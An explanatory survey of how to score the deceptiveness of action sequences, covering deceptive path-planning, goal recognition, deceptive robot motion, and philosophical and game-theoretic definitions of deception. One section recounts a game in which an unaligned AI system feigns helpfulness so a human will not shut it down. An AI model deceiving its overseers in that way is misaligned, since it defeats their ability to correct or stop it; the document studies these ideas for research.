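# Measuring how deceptive a sequence of actions is

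## The setting: an agent, an observer and several possible goals

A measure of deceptiveness is a formula that takes a sequence of actions and returns a number for how much those actions mislead an observer. The agent pursues one of several plausible goals, and the observer watches what it does and tries to work out which one. Some sequences reveal the goal at once, while others point to the wrong goal or keep the observer guessing, and a good formula distinguishes these cases. Most proposed measures come from computer science, chiefly from work on automated planning and robots, where a researcher can write down a route exactly and compute how long each alternative would have been.

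Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) starts with a convoy, the agent, escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer plans to send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear. Learning the destination only when the convoy arrives is of little use, because the assassin needs time to get there. Under full observation, the observer eventually sees the agent reach its true goal whichever route it takes, so the choice of route can affect only what the observer believes along the way.

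### Inferring a goal from costs

The observer's task is goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. Henry Kautz and James Allen formalized the problem in 1986, and the traditional method was to keep a library of plans and find the one that best matched the agent's behaviour so far. Libraries take a lot of work to write, and they are nearly unworkable for movement through a city, where the number of routes between two places is practically unlimited. Masters and Sardina (2019) recount in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner replaced the library in 2009 and 2010 with a planner, a program that finds the lowest-cost way to reach a goal. They reasoned that an agent will not usually waste much effort on the way to its goal, so the cost of its behaviour is evidence about where it is going.

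The observer infers the agent's goal using Bayes' rule. Before the agent moves, the observer gives each goal a prior probability. After seeing some actions, the observer multiplies each prior by the likelihood of those actions given that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Masters and Sardina take the priors to be equal, so only the likelihoods make one goal more probable than another. The likelihood for each goal depends on the difference between two lengths, that of the shortest path to the goal through every place where the observer has seen the agent, and that of the shortest path without this constraint. If the agent has kept to a shortest path, the difference is zero. The further the agent has strayed, the larger the difference and the less likely the goal.

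Ramirez and Geffner's own 2010 formula was slightly different in that it subtracted the lowest cost of any plan that departs from the observed actions somewhere, which is awkward to compute. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), proved that the simpler subtraction gives the same value unless every lowest-cost path to the goal runs through the observations. They could produce an exception only by constructing one deliberately, with three goals to the north of the start, one of them due north. After the agent had gone north for a while, the older formula gave the goal due north a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while the simpler one gave all three 0.333.

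For movement through a map, the observer can do with less still. The cost of a path through the observed places splits into what the agent has already spent and what it would still have to spend from its current position. The amount already spent is the same whichever goal the agent has in mind, so it drops out when the observer compares goals. What remains is the *cost difference*. For a goal g and a current position n,

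cost difference = (cheapest cost from n to g) − (cheapest cost from the start to g).

A negative value means the agent is nearer to g than when it started. The second term keeps nearby goals from having an unfair advantage, because a goal three units from the start and one thirty units away both have a cost difference of zero before the agent moves.

The observer model turns cost differences into beliefs:

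P(g | n) is proportional to exp(−b × cost difference of g at n).

The positive number b sets how strongly the observer treats a detour as evidence against a goal. Each extra unit of cost multiplies a goal's score by exp(−b), which is about 0.61 when b is 0.5. As b approaches zero, the goals look increasingly alike to the observer. When b is large, a step or two is enough to make the observer nearly certain of the goal. Changing b never changes which goal scores highest.

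The plain exponential matters because it lets the observer work out each goal's probability from the agent's position alone. Ramirez and Geffner put the cost difference through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, and with that function position alone fixes only the ranking of the goals. In the 2017 tests on maps of connected rooms, the position-only version reproduced the exact probabilities of the full-history version in only 24 to 37 per cent of cases. Masters and Sardina at first blamed a loss of numerical precision, but in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) they traced the mismatch to the sigmoid itself. It gives each goal a score of 1/(1+a), where a is exp(b × the goal's extra cost). The added 1 reduces the leading goal's score by the largest proportion, because that goal has the smallest a. A pointless loop in the path raises every a, so this effect shrinks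 and the leading goal's probability rises. In their example with three goals and b at 0.1, that probability was 0.420 when the agent first reached a certain cell, 0.466 after one loop back to the same cell and 0.482 by the tenth visit. An observer should not grow more confident because the agent walks in circles. With the exponential, a loop multiplies every goal's score by the same factor, which rescaling removes, so the probability is 0.482 on every visit.

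Under this model, the observer's beliefs depend only on where the agent is and where it started, so an analyst can calculate them for every cell of a map before the agent moves. Masters and Sardina identify three features of navigation that make this possible. The agent's location completely describes its situation, the observer knows the starting point, and the agent cannot travel the segments of a path in a different order or two at a time. Other planning problems often lack the last feature, since an agent may be able to do its subtasks in either order.

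This convenience has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Suppose one passenger walks straight from an airport entrance to a spot in the terminal, and another reaches the same spot after zigzagging between half a dozen other gates. The model gives the observer the same beliefs about both, although most people would be less sure about the passenger who zigzagged. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) takes the history into account. Its agents learn from rewards, and its model observer calculates how much worse each action was than the best one available for a given goal, then adds up these shortfalls over the whole sequence. If a unit of cost counts the same whenever it is incurred, the sum reduces to the cost so far plus the change in the cost remaining, and the cost so far cancels as before. With discounting, which gives later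 rewards less weight, the cancellation generally fails, and the observer can hold different beliefs about two agents at the same spot.

### Hiding the true and showing the false

Masters and Sardina used a theory of deception in war to define what it means for a route to mislead this observer. J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley developed the theory in 1979. Their book came out under the joint pen name J. Barton Bowyer, which is why computer scientists cite Bell, Whaley and Bowyer side by side. Bell and Whaley (1982), in *Cheating and Deception*, divide deception into hiding the truth and showing the false, and hold that both are always present to some degree.

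One of Bell and Whaley's cases is the British attack on Quebec in 1759. General Wolfe kept his army out of sight by taking it up a goat trail that the French commander had thought no army could climb. The advance party showed the few guards it met something false by speaking French to them. Bell and Whaley also describe a military principle of "alternative goals", in which a commander keeps two objectives open so the enemy has to guess between them. They add that the same trick can work repeatedly, even on the same victim.

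The technical names are *dissimulation* for hiding the true and *simulation* for showing the false. Liu and colleagues note that each has three variations in the original theory. Pappa and Dirie (2025), who use the framework in cyber security, give masking (making the real thing invisible) as an example of dissimulation and inventing (fabricating something that is not there) as an example of simulation.

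Masters and Sardina apply the distinction to paths using the observer's beliefs about where the agent is going, which is the only fact at issue. Simulation occurs at a step if the observer considers some decoy goal strictly more probable than the true one. Dissimulation occurs if the true goal doesn't stand out because some decoy is at least as probable. Every case of simulation is therefore also a case of dissimulation, much as Bell and Whaley would expect, but a tie between the true goal and the most probable decoy is only dissimulation.

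If simulation succeeds, the assassin goes to the wrong place and the VIP survives. If dissimulation succeeds without simulation, the person directing the assassin does not know where to send him, but still has a one in five chance of guessing correctly if there are five equally likely destinations. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same uncertainty with an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations. The driver takes a road that makes some progress towards all three but is not the best route to any of them. A later turn probably rules out one destination and leaves the observer undecided between the other two.

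### Three routes on a grid

A smaller map makes it possible to compare measures by hand. An agent moves on an open grid, one unit up, down, left or right at a time, and each step costs 1. It starts at (0,0). Its true goal is at (4,6), and there is one decoy goal at (−4,6). The lowest cost from the start to either goal is 10, and 210 shortest paths lead to each, so the exception to the simpler formula never arises. The observer knows all this except which goal is the true one, and has b = 0.5.

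Suppose the agent steps right, to (1,0). The true goal is now 9 steps away, for a cost difference of −1. The decoy is 11 steps away, for a cost difference of +1. The scores are exp(0.5) = 1.649 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and the true goal's share of the total is 0.731. A step up, by contrast, brings both goals one unit closer and changes nothing. The same holds everywhere between the two goals: at horizontal position x and height y, the cost differences are −x−y for the true goal and x−y for the decoy, the height cancels, and the belief in the true goal is

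1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The expression is simple partly because of the choice of b. In general the exponent is −2bx, so after the step to the right a more sceptical observer with b = 0.1 would move only to 0.55, and a more trusting one with b = 1 would move to 0.88.

Three routes serve as test cases. Route A goes 4 steps right and then 6 up, for a total of 10 steps. Route B goes 6 up and then 4 right, also for a total of 10. Route C goes 3 left, 6 up and then 7 right, for a total of 16. The table lists the agent's position and the observer's belief in the true goal after each step. The belief in the decoy is 1 minus the belief in the true goal.

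| Step | Route A: position | Belief | Route B: position | Belief | Route C: position | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 0.500 | (0,0) | 0.500 | (0,0) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (1,0) | 0.731 | (0,1) | 0.500 | (−1,0) | 0.269 |
| 2 | (2,0) | 0.881 | (0,2) | 0.500 | (−2,0) | 0.119 |
| 3 | (3,0) | 0.953 | (0,3) | 0.500 | (−3,0) | 0.047 |
| 4 | (4,0) | 0.982 | (0,4) | 0.500 | (−3,1) | 0.047 |
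| 5 | (4,1) | 0.982 | (0,5) | 0.500 | (−3,2) | 0.047 |
| 6 | (4,2) | 0.982 | (0,6) | 0.500 | (−3,3) | 0.047 |
| 7 | (4,3) | 0.982 | (1,6) | 0.731 | (−3,4) | 0.047 |
| 8 | (4,4) | 0.982 | (2,6) | 0.881 | (−3,5) | 0.047 |
| 9 | (4,5) | 0.982 | (3,6) | 0.953 | (−3,6) | 0.047 |
| 10 | (4,6) | 0.982 | (4,6) | 0.982 | (−2,6) | 0.119 |
| 11 | | | | | (−1,6) | 0.269 |
| 12 | | | | | (0,6) | 0.500 |
| 13 | | | | | (1,6) | 0.731 |
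| 14 | | | | | (2,6) | 0.881 |
| 15 | | | | | (3,6) | 0.953 |
| 16 | | | | | (4,6) | 0.982 |

The belief stops at 0.982 even when the agent has arrived, because the formula uses only the agent's position, and an agent at (4,6) might be passing through. Masters and Sardina deal with this by assuming one more observation, in which the observer sees the agent stay where it is.

On Route A, an observer can be almost sure of the agent's goal within four steps. On Route B, the agent uses ambiguity, keeping both goals equally likely while it moves up. On Route C, it uses exaggeration, strongly suggesting that the decoy is its goal before it doubles back.

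### From beliefs to a score

The most basic decision in turning a column of beliefs into a score is whose beliefs to use. At step 9 of Route C the agent is beside the decoy, and at step 10 it turns away. A person watching would probably then stop believing that the decoy was the goal. The model observer still gives the decoy a probability of 0.88, because its calculation leaves out where the agent has just been. That observer is also naive, meaning that it does not allow for the possibility of deception. Masters and Sardina think this is reasonable for a single encounter but concede that an observer who met the same agent repeatedly would adapt. Liu and colleagues tested their agents on a naive recognition program and also on 69 people who were not naive. A deceptiveness score always depends on the choice of observer, because the same route can fool one and not another.

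The observer's errors at each step must also be combined into a score for the whole path. Adding them up makes a long route look deceptive partly because it is long, and Route C has six more steps than the others. Averaging them removes that advantage, but an agent can then dilute a revealing stretch by lingering somewhere uninformative. Another option is to ignore most of the path and measure only how near the agent gets to its true goal before that goal becomes, for good, the single most probable one. The place where this happens is called the last deceptive point.

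For the first six steps of Route B, the observer correctly judges the two goals equally likely and so believes nothing false. These steps are deceptive only if ambiguity counts as deception, so a measure that rewards only belief in the decoy will score them very differently from one that rewards uncertainty. Route B is also a shortest path, so an agent that isn't considering an observer might take it by chance. A formula based only on the observer's beliefs cannot distinguish that agent from one that intends to mislead.

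Finally, the table leaves out how much farther the agent travels to deceive the observer and what effect the deception has. Route C adds six units to the agent's path. Whether this detour helps the agent depends on what the observer can do with a correct belief. Suppose the observer can block one goal, needs four steps to do so, and acts once a goal is more likely than not. On Route B, the true goal's probability passes one half at step 7, three steps before the agent arrives, so the observer is too late to block it. On Route C, it passes one half at step 13, again three steps before arrival, but the observer has long since gone to block the decoy. If the observer can make only one attempt, the detour gives the agent no advantage over Route B. If blocking the wrong goal uses up significant resources, Route C harms the observer in a way that Route B does not.

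## Why earlier accounts of deception gave no score for a sequence of actions

A table of beliefs like the one for Routes A, B and C requires a formula that turns movements into probabilities, and convenient formulas of that kind date from about 2010. The study of deception is much older. Philosophers, military historians, game theorists, psychologists and roboticists had all written about it, and they could answer most of their questions without scoring a particular path.

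### What counts as deception

Philosophers have mostly tried to say which acts count as deception. They propose a list of conditions, look for a case that the list gets wrong, and revise the list. James Mahon follows this method through the literature on lying in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that the speaker believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, but he has not deceived the guards about where his comrade is. Mahon also discusses Mary, who went out with her ex-boyfriend last night. When her current boyfriend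 asks if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, she tries to deceive him without lying, by answering truthfully that her ex-boyfriend has been ill for two weeks.

A route, like a faked limp, can't be a lie in this sense, because a lie requires a statement, and a statement requires words or other conventional signs. A route can still be deception, which the philosopher Thomas Carson defines as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. *The Intent to Deceive*, a 1977 article by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, also counts keeping someone from acquiring a true belief as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether this counts as a question still in dispute. The first six steps of Route B only leave the observer undecided, so whether they are deception depends on that question.

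However philosophers define deception, any given act will either count as deceptive or not. These definitions also treat belief as all or nothing, whereas on Route C the observer's belief in the true goal falls from 0.27 after one step to 0.05 after three. Carson's definition gives no way to tell whether the third step made the deception worse.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) formalised Carson's definition in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game whose arrows show which variables affect others and what each player can see when making a decision. They define beliefs and intentions in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. It intends to influence something if that influence was its reason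 for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been secured. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and then the target decides whether to attack. Escaping attack is worth 2 to the signaller, and doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak) is worth 1. If the target attacks only signallers that retreat, a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. The target then never attacks, just as if it knew the signaller was strong, though it would have attacked a signaller it knew was weak. A weak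 signaller therefore deceives the target. A submarine crew that honestly reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel does not deceive the other crew, even if that crew misunderstands, and a tennis umpire who calls a ball in by mistake does not deceive anyone either.

The war game also shows that a good definition of deception may not provide a way to measure it. Strong and weak signallers both defend, so the target assigns a probability of 0.9 to the signaller being strong both before and after seeing it defend. A score for how far an action moves a belief, such as the one the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed for signals, would be zero here, while a score for how firmly the target believes something false would be high. Ward and colleagues don't have to choose between these scores, because they only need to determine whether deception took place. They acknowledge that treating belief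 as all or nothing may be less precise than a continuous metric, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

### Intention or effect

Intention is a separate obstacle to scoring a path, since two agents with different intentions can take the same path. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) note that philosophers broadly agree that a deceiver deliberately fosters or maintains a false belief. They think belief and intention are problematic notions for machines, and point out that some researchers define deception by behaviour instead. They quote a 2021 survey, *Characterising Deception in AI*, in which an agent is deceptive "if its behaviour has the potential to mislead". In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) also define deception by its effect, as systematically leading others to believe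 false things in pursuit of some result other than the truth.

Effect-based definitions make a score possible because paths vary in their potential to mislead, and an analyst can calculate a path's effect on a model observer without knowing the agent's reasons. But these definitions also count accidents as deception. The submarine crew with the noisy channel would be deceptive, as would an agent that took Route B by chance. Park and his co-authors exclude some accidents by requiring the false beliefs to be systematic and to serve an outcome, but a pattern becomes visible only over many cases, so their definition is hard to apply to one path.

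Which kind of definition is better depends on the purpose. Blaming an agent for misleading people requires evidence of intention, which no score computed from the path alone will provide. But someone planning the VIP's convoy needs to know what the assassin's controller will believe, regardless of the driver's intentions. The survey's definition covers behaviour with the potential to mislead but doesn't measure that potential, so it would need a formula before anyone could use it to rank two routes.

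### Kinds of deception

Bell and Whaley's theory of deception in war sorts deceptions into kinds but does not rank them, even though two routes that both "show the false" can differ greatly in how convincing they are.

Some recent work in computer science still defines deception by kind. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deceptive policy, where a policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation. A policy is diversionary if the observer's inference about the agent's goals is wrong in any way, targeted if the observer infers a particular wrong set of goals chosen in advance, and equivocal if the observer finds the true set and the chosen wrong set equally likely. Each is a yes-or-no condition. The paper does seek a mathematical bound for one quantity, the reward that an agent gives up to deceive.

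Suppose the observer on the grid always names the goal it finds more probable. Route C would then be targeted if the observer stopped watching after nine steps, equivocal if it stopped after twelve, and neither if it watched to the end. A single label for the whole route doesn't show these changes. It also doesn't distinguish a belief of 0.27 in the true goal from one of 0.05, since the observer names the decoy in both cases.

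### What a game is worth

Game theorists attach their numbers to strategies, which are complete plans for playing a game. In an equilibrium, no player can do better if only that player changes strategy. If one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is what each side can expect on average when both play well.

João Hespanha, an engineer who works on control and game theory, applied this kind of analysis to deception. As Masters and Sardina summarize his 2006 account, an observer who does not know what to believe must decide as if she had seen nothing. They connect this with a 2005 experiment by Philip Root and colleagues, in which drones scouted a route for ground forces while an enemy watched. The planning system chose a ground path, then sent the drones over that path and every other road that could carry military traffic, so the defender had to choose among several routes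 that looked equally likely. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, describe a similar result for "deception games", in which one player can distort a signal before the other receives it and does best by distorting it completely.

Results like these don't distinguish between ways of keeping the observer ignorant. Suppose that on the grid either goal is equally likely to be the true one, and that the observer must decide after six steps which to block. If the agent always starts by going straight up, as on Route B, the observer chooses correctly half the time. Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin, moves three columns towards the side it selects, climbs six rows and then heads for its true goal. Half the time it takes a detour like Route C. An observer who knows about the coin learns nothing from the first nine steps, so again chooses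 correctly half the time. The observer can always do that well by guessing, so the value of the game is one half, and both strategies achieve it. At step 6, however, the naive observer in the table, who doesn't know about the coin, is undecided on Route B but gives the decoy a probability of 0.95 on Route C.

Payoffs also don't measure the observer's error. The 2022 paper includes a game between an AI system and a human who can shut it down. The system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's preferences, and the human cannot see which. The system gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. It gets 1 more for acting according to its type (helping people if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and loses 1 for acting against it. If the human shuts down only systems that don't help, an unaligned system gets 9 by helping and −9 by not helping, so it helps.

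Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, the system must have an incentive to influence the human's decision that would disappear if the human could see the system's type, and the human must decide differently than they would if they could see it. Both conditions hold here, so the incentive exists. The difference in payoffs, 18, is not a good score for deception, because it would rise to 38 if staying on were worth 20 and shutdown −20, even though the human would see the same behaviour and draw the same conclusions from it.

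### How well people detect lies

Psychologists who measure deception have usually scored the person who hears the lie. In a typical experiment, some participants lie, others tell the truth, and judges try to say which is which. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people are right about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. That figure describes judges in general. A researcher could also calculate what share of the judges a particular liar fooled. This would be a graded score, but it would apply to the complete message and would not show at what point the judges went wrong.

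Jiun-Yin Jian, Toshihiko Matsuka and Jeffrey Nickerson came much closer to the problem of paths in 2006, when they asked whether people could recognize deception from a drawn route. According to Masters and Sardina, participants imagined that they were under surveillance and drew a path on paper from a start to a goal, trying to hide their destination. The researchers identified 38 strategies in the drawings, including heading straight for a decoy, but did not rank them. The drawings are good evidence of what people think will mislead an observer, but finding out which strategies work requires a separate experiment or a model of the observer. Masters and Sardina used the straight line to a decoy as the baseline for their own work.

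### Robots that deceive

Roboticists needed a machine that could deceive, and they judged it by results. Wagner and Arkin describe *Acting Deceptively* as arguably the first detailed examination of robot deception. They borrow a definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition covers a grasshopper's camouflage as well as a general's planned deception.

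One of their algorithms determines when the robot should deceive. It estimates how much the robot's outcome depends on the other party and how closely the two parties' interests agree. It returns "true" if the dependence is high enough and the agreement low enough. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, qualifies, but a purely cooperative game does not. Of 1,000 situations with random payoffs, 19.1 per cent qualified. The algorithm assesses only the situation, before the robot has done anything that could mislead anyone.

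Another algorithm, by Wagner and Arkin, chooses how to deceive and computes much of what a score requires. In the simulated version, a robot hides in one of three corridors and plants a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks. A second robot then searches one corridor. The hider predicts what the seeker will conclude using a Bayesian network, a model of how the clues depend on the hiding place. For example, if all three clues point to the right-hand corridor, the seeker should give that corridor a probability of 0.931 and the others 0.0345 each. The hider then compares the payoffs the seeker would expect with those the hider wants it to expect, and picks the clue that brings them closest together. The algorithm therefore computes one number for the observer's belief and another for its distance from the intended belief. Wagner and Arkin used both to select a clue, and reported how often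 the seeker went to the wrong corridor.

The seeker chose the wrong corridor in 78 per cent of simulated games when the hider had no information about the seeker's sensors, and in 95 per cent when it had complete information about them. A seeker picking at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time, so 78 per cent is only a modest improvement on leaving no clue. With real robots, the hider knocked over coloured markers on the way to one hiding place, then went to another, and it escaped in 15 of 20 trials. Against a seeker choosing at random, a hider would escape at least 15 times in 20 about 30 per cent of the time. Random search may be the wrong comparison, though, because the markers would have revealed the location of a hider that went straight to its hiding place.

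Wagner and Arkin deliberately did not test their algorithm against a control, because in a new area "without established metrics or ground truth" even a significant improvement might only show that the control was weak. A success rate is also measured over a series of trials. In any one trial the hider is either found or not, and that outcome is weak evidence of how misleading its route was.

Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin's 2012 work with robots modelled on food-hoarding squirrels had the same limitation. A robot that judged that it was being watched visited some empty caches as well as the real ones, and a competitor used what it saw to decide which caches to raid. The deceptive robots kept their food significantly longer than the others. The time before a theft is a graded measure, but it also depends on how many caches there are and how fast the competitor works. The effect on the food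 is the same whether the competitor fails to notice a visit to an empty cache or notices it and isn't convinced.

Earlier programs deceived by making assertions. In *Strategic Deception in Agents* (2004), Christian built a planner that tells another agent a mixture of true and false statements. The planner looks for a plan that would achieve both agents' goals, then tells the lies needed to make that plan look feasible and to rule out other plans the target might like as much. The deception succeeds if the target's plan achieves the deceiver's goals. Christian also reviews MOUTH-OF-TRUTH, a program by Valeria Carofiglio and Fiorella de Rosis that uses degrees of belief to pick the statements most likely to make the target doubt itself or draw a false conclusion. A designer can label each statement true or false in advance, but not an action such as a step to the left, because whether it misleads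 depends on what the observer infers from it.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

The nearest precursor to a score for paths came from work on making goals easier to recognize. In 2014 Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced goal recognition design, altering an environment so that an observer can tell sooner where an agent is going. They tried to reduce the environment's *worst-case distinctiveness*, the greatest number of steps an agent can take, on any path open to it, without revealing its goal. If the agent always follows a lowest-cost path, its goal stays hidden as long as its steps so far could begin a lowest-cost path to more than one goal.

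On the grid, worst-case distinctiveness is 6, because the agent can take six steps up while staying on a shortest path to either goal before it has to turn. Blocking the step from (0,0) to (0,1) would reduce this to 0, because the agent would have to start by going left or right. Both goals would still be 10 steps away. Masters and Sardina observe that a change like this can also help a deceiver, who can now point the observer to the decoy from the first step.

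The number describes the grid, so it is 6 whether the agent takes Route A or Route B. To score a single path instead, we could count the steps the agent takes along it before the observer can rule out every goal but one. Route A would then score 0 and Route B would score 6, but Route C would have no score because it is not a lowest-cost path. In 2015 Keren, Gal and Karpas extended their work to agents that may exceed the lowest cost by a fixed budget. With a budget of 6, the agent may take up to 16 steps to reach either goal, and the observer can rule out a goal only when the agent can no longer reach it within that limit.

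| Extra steps allowed | Route A | Route B | Route C | Worst-case distinctiveness of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | not allowed | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

An agent could match Route C's 12 by stepping back and forth between (0,0) and (0,1) for six steps and then following Route B, although nobody watching would think it was heading for the decoy. Without a budget, the agent could keep stepping back and forth and raise the count indefinitely. Masters and Sardina identify this as the problem with counting steps, and it led them to measure progress towards the goal instead.

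In worst-case distinctiveness, the observer also knows only whether each goal is possible or ruled out. After nine steps of Route C, with a budget of 6, both goals are still possible, but the decoy looks about twenty times as likely as the true goal. The count doesn't reflect this difference because it measures how long an agent can hide its true goal, not whether the agent's actions suggest a false one.

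### Whether the gap was real

Masters and Sardina claimed in 2017 that deceptive paths had appeared in the literature in various guises but not, to their knowledge, as the solution to a path-planning problem. This claim is about how earlier researchers had framed the problem, and it leaves open whether anyone had already scored deceptive movement in some other setting.

By 2014–15, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa already had an objective function for deceptive motion, which gives a movement a better score the less probable the true goal looks to an observer along the way. Masters and Sardina's references include several works on robots, including Shim and Arkin's, but nothing by Dragan. The gap was therefore partly due to a lack of contact between researchers in robot motion and researchers in planning and goal recognition.

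Earlier accounts probably also lacked the tools. Scoring a path requires an observer model that assigns a probability to each goal during the movement, and general methods for this were still new in 2010. Ramirez and Geffner published theirs in 2009 and 2010, and the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a related account of how people infer goals in 2009. The availability of such models probably helps explain why two groups developed measures within a few years of each other.

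*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) compared a new algorithm with Dragan's and with Masters and Sardina's in studies with human observers. The studies measured how often people predicted the wrong goal and how confident they were when they did. In 2023, Price and colleagues cited both groups but still called quantifying deception a dilemma, because successful deception often leads an agent away from the goal it has to reach.

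## Deceptive robot motion: how little the observer believes in the true goal

Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa adapted their objective function for deceptive motion from earlier work on making a robot's goal easy to infer. Someone clearing a table with a robot, for example, needs to see early which object the robot is reaching for. *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) described a program that adjusts a robot's movements to make this easier. Dragan and Srinivasa scored a movement's legibility by averaging the observer's probability for the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), an earlier version of which appeared in 2014 as *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, used the same probability but defined the best movement as the one that keeps it lowest.

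### The inference formula

Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Their cost, C, is the square of the robot's speed added up over the movement, which is smallest for a straight line at constant speed. If the robot started at S and is now at Q, the observer's probability for a goal G is

P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path from S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G).

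Here V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, P(G) is the prior, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G via the path so far with the lowest cost of reaching G from the start.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, derives the exponential by assuming that the observer expects a certain average cost for movements and nothing else. Dragan uses the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy for that average cost, because it assumes the least beyond the average itself. This makes a path's probability proportional to exp(−cost). The probability of a particular opening, given a goal, is then the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths that begin with that opening and end at the goal, divided by the same sum over all paths from the start to the goal. Summing over every path is impractical for an arm with many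 joints, so Dragan approximates each sum from its lowest-cost path. For a quadratic cost such as squared speed, the correction terms in this approximation don't affect the comparison between goals, and Bayes' rule gives the formula above.

The cost of the path so far cancels, as it did for Masters and Sardina, which leaves exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)), or exp(−cost difference). This gives the same naive observer as in the grid example, with b set to 1 or absorbed into the units of cost, so the observer's beliefs again depend only on the start and the current position.

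The score for a whole movement ξ is the integral of this probability over time:

∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt.

Lower values mean more deception. A movement scores low if the observer thinks the true goal very unlikely, and lower still if this lasts for more of the movement. The integral is less strict than the definition Dragan and colleagues start from, in which deceptive motion tricks the observer into believing that the robot is *not* moving towards its true goal. An observer who gives two goals a probability of one half each has no such belief, but this still counts as half as good as complete deception. The score also doesn't depend on the robot's reasons. Dragan and colleagues consider this useful because a robot that can compute the score can avoid misleading people by accident.

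### Exaggeration, switching and ambiguity

Minimizing the integral gives one kind of deceptive path. Dragan and colleagues wrote separate objectives for three strategies that they had seen people use:

| Strategy | Objective |
|---|---|
| Exaggeration | maximize ∫ P(decoy goal) dt |
| Switching | maximize ∫ P(σ(t)) dt, where σ(t) is the goal to suggest at time t |
| Ambiguity | minimize ∫ \|P(true goal) − P(decoy goal)\| dt |

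Every probability in the table is the observer's, given the path up to time t. For switching, the designer has to supply σ. In the researchers' default, the motion suggested the decoy during the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal during the second and fourth.

To find a path, the program starts with the straight line to the true goal and bends it a little at a time in whichever direction most improves the objective. For exaggeration, this produces a smooth curve that swings out past the direct line to the decoy before turning back.

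With two goals, exaggeration must score best on the integral. The two probabilities add up to one, so raising the decoy's lowers the true goal's, and the exaggeration objective is the integral in another form. A perfectly ambiguous path can't bring the true goal's probability below one half, and a switching path deliberately raises it for half of the time. Exaggeration's score is therefore no evidence that it deceives anyone. It shows that a path scores better on this measure for making the observer confidently wrong than for leaving the observer unsure.

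With more goals, the preference weakens. If there are five equally likely goals, an ambiguous path already keeps the probability of the true goal at 0.2. Exaggerating towards a chosen decoy is also no longer the same as minimizing the integral. Suppose one path leaves the observer with probabilities of 0.1 for the true goal and 0.9 for a single decoy, and another leaves 0.1 for the true goal and 0.45 for each of two decoys. The integral is the same for both paths, but the exaggeration objective scores the first higher, which matters to someone who wants the assassin at one particular address.

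A further problem, found in work on legibility, is that the formula mispredicts what viewers believe when a movement is extremely exaggerated. With squared speed as the cost and two goals, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a robot can always make its goal more probable under the formula by swinging out further. (On the grid, this stops once the agent is level with the decoy column. The belief in the true goal then stays at 0.018 however much further left the agent goes.) But when they showed 90 people the first half of a movement with no, moderate or extreme exaggeration, confidence in the correct goal was highest for the moderate movement, and people who saw the extreme one were more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither goal. The formula can't represent "neither", because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the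 cost of the movement and trusted the formula only below the cap. They tested movements that exaggerated towards the true goal, but the arithmetic is the same for a decoy, so extreme deceptive exaggeration probably fails in the same way.

### What people draw when they want to deceive

The three strategies came from a drawing study. Dragan and colleagues asked six people and a senior animation designer to plan paths for a simple on-screen robot character that could express itself only by moving. Each participant first drew the path they would normally expect the robot to take. All of them drew a straight line, which supports the choice of cost function. They then drew a deceptive path and explained it.

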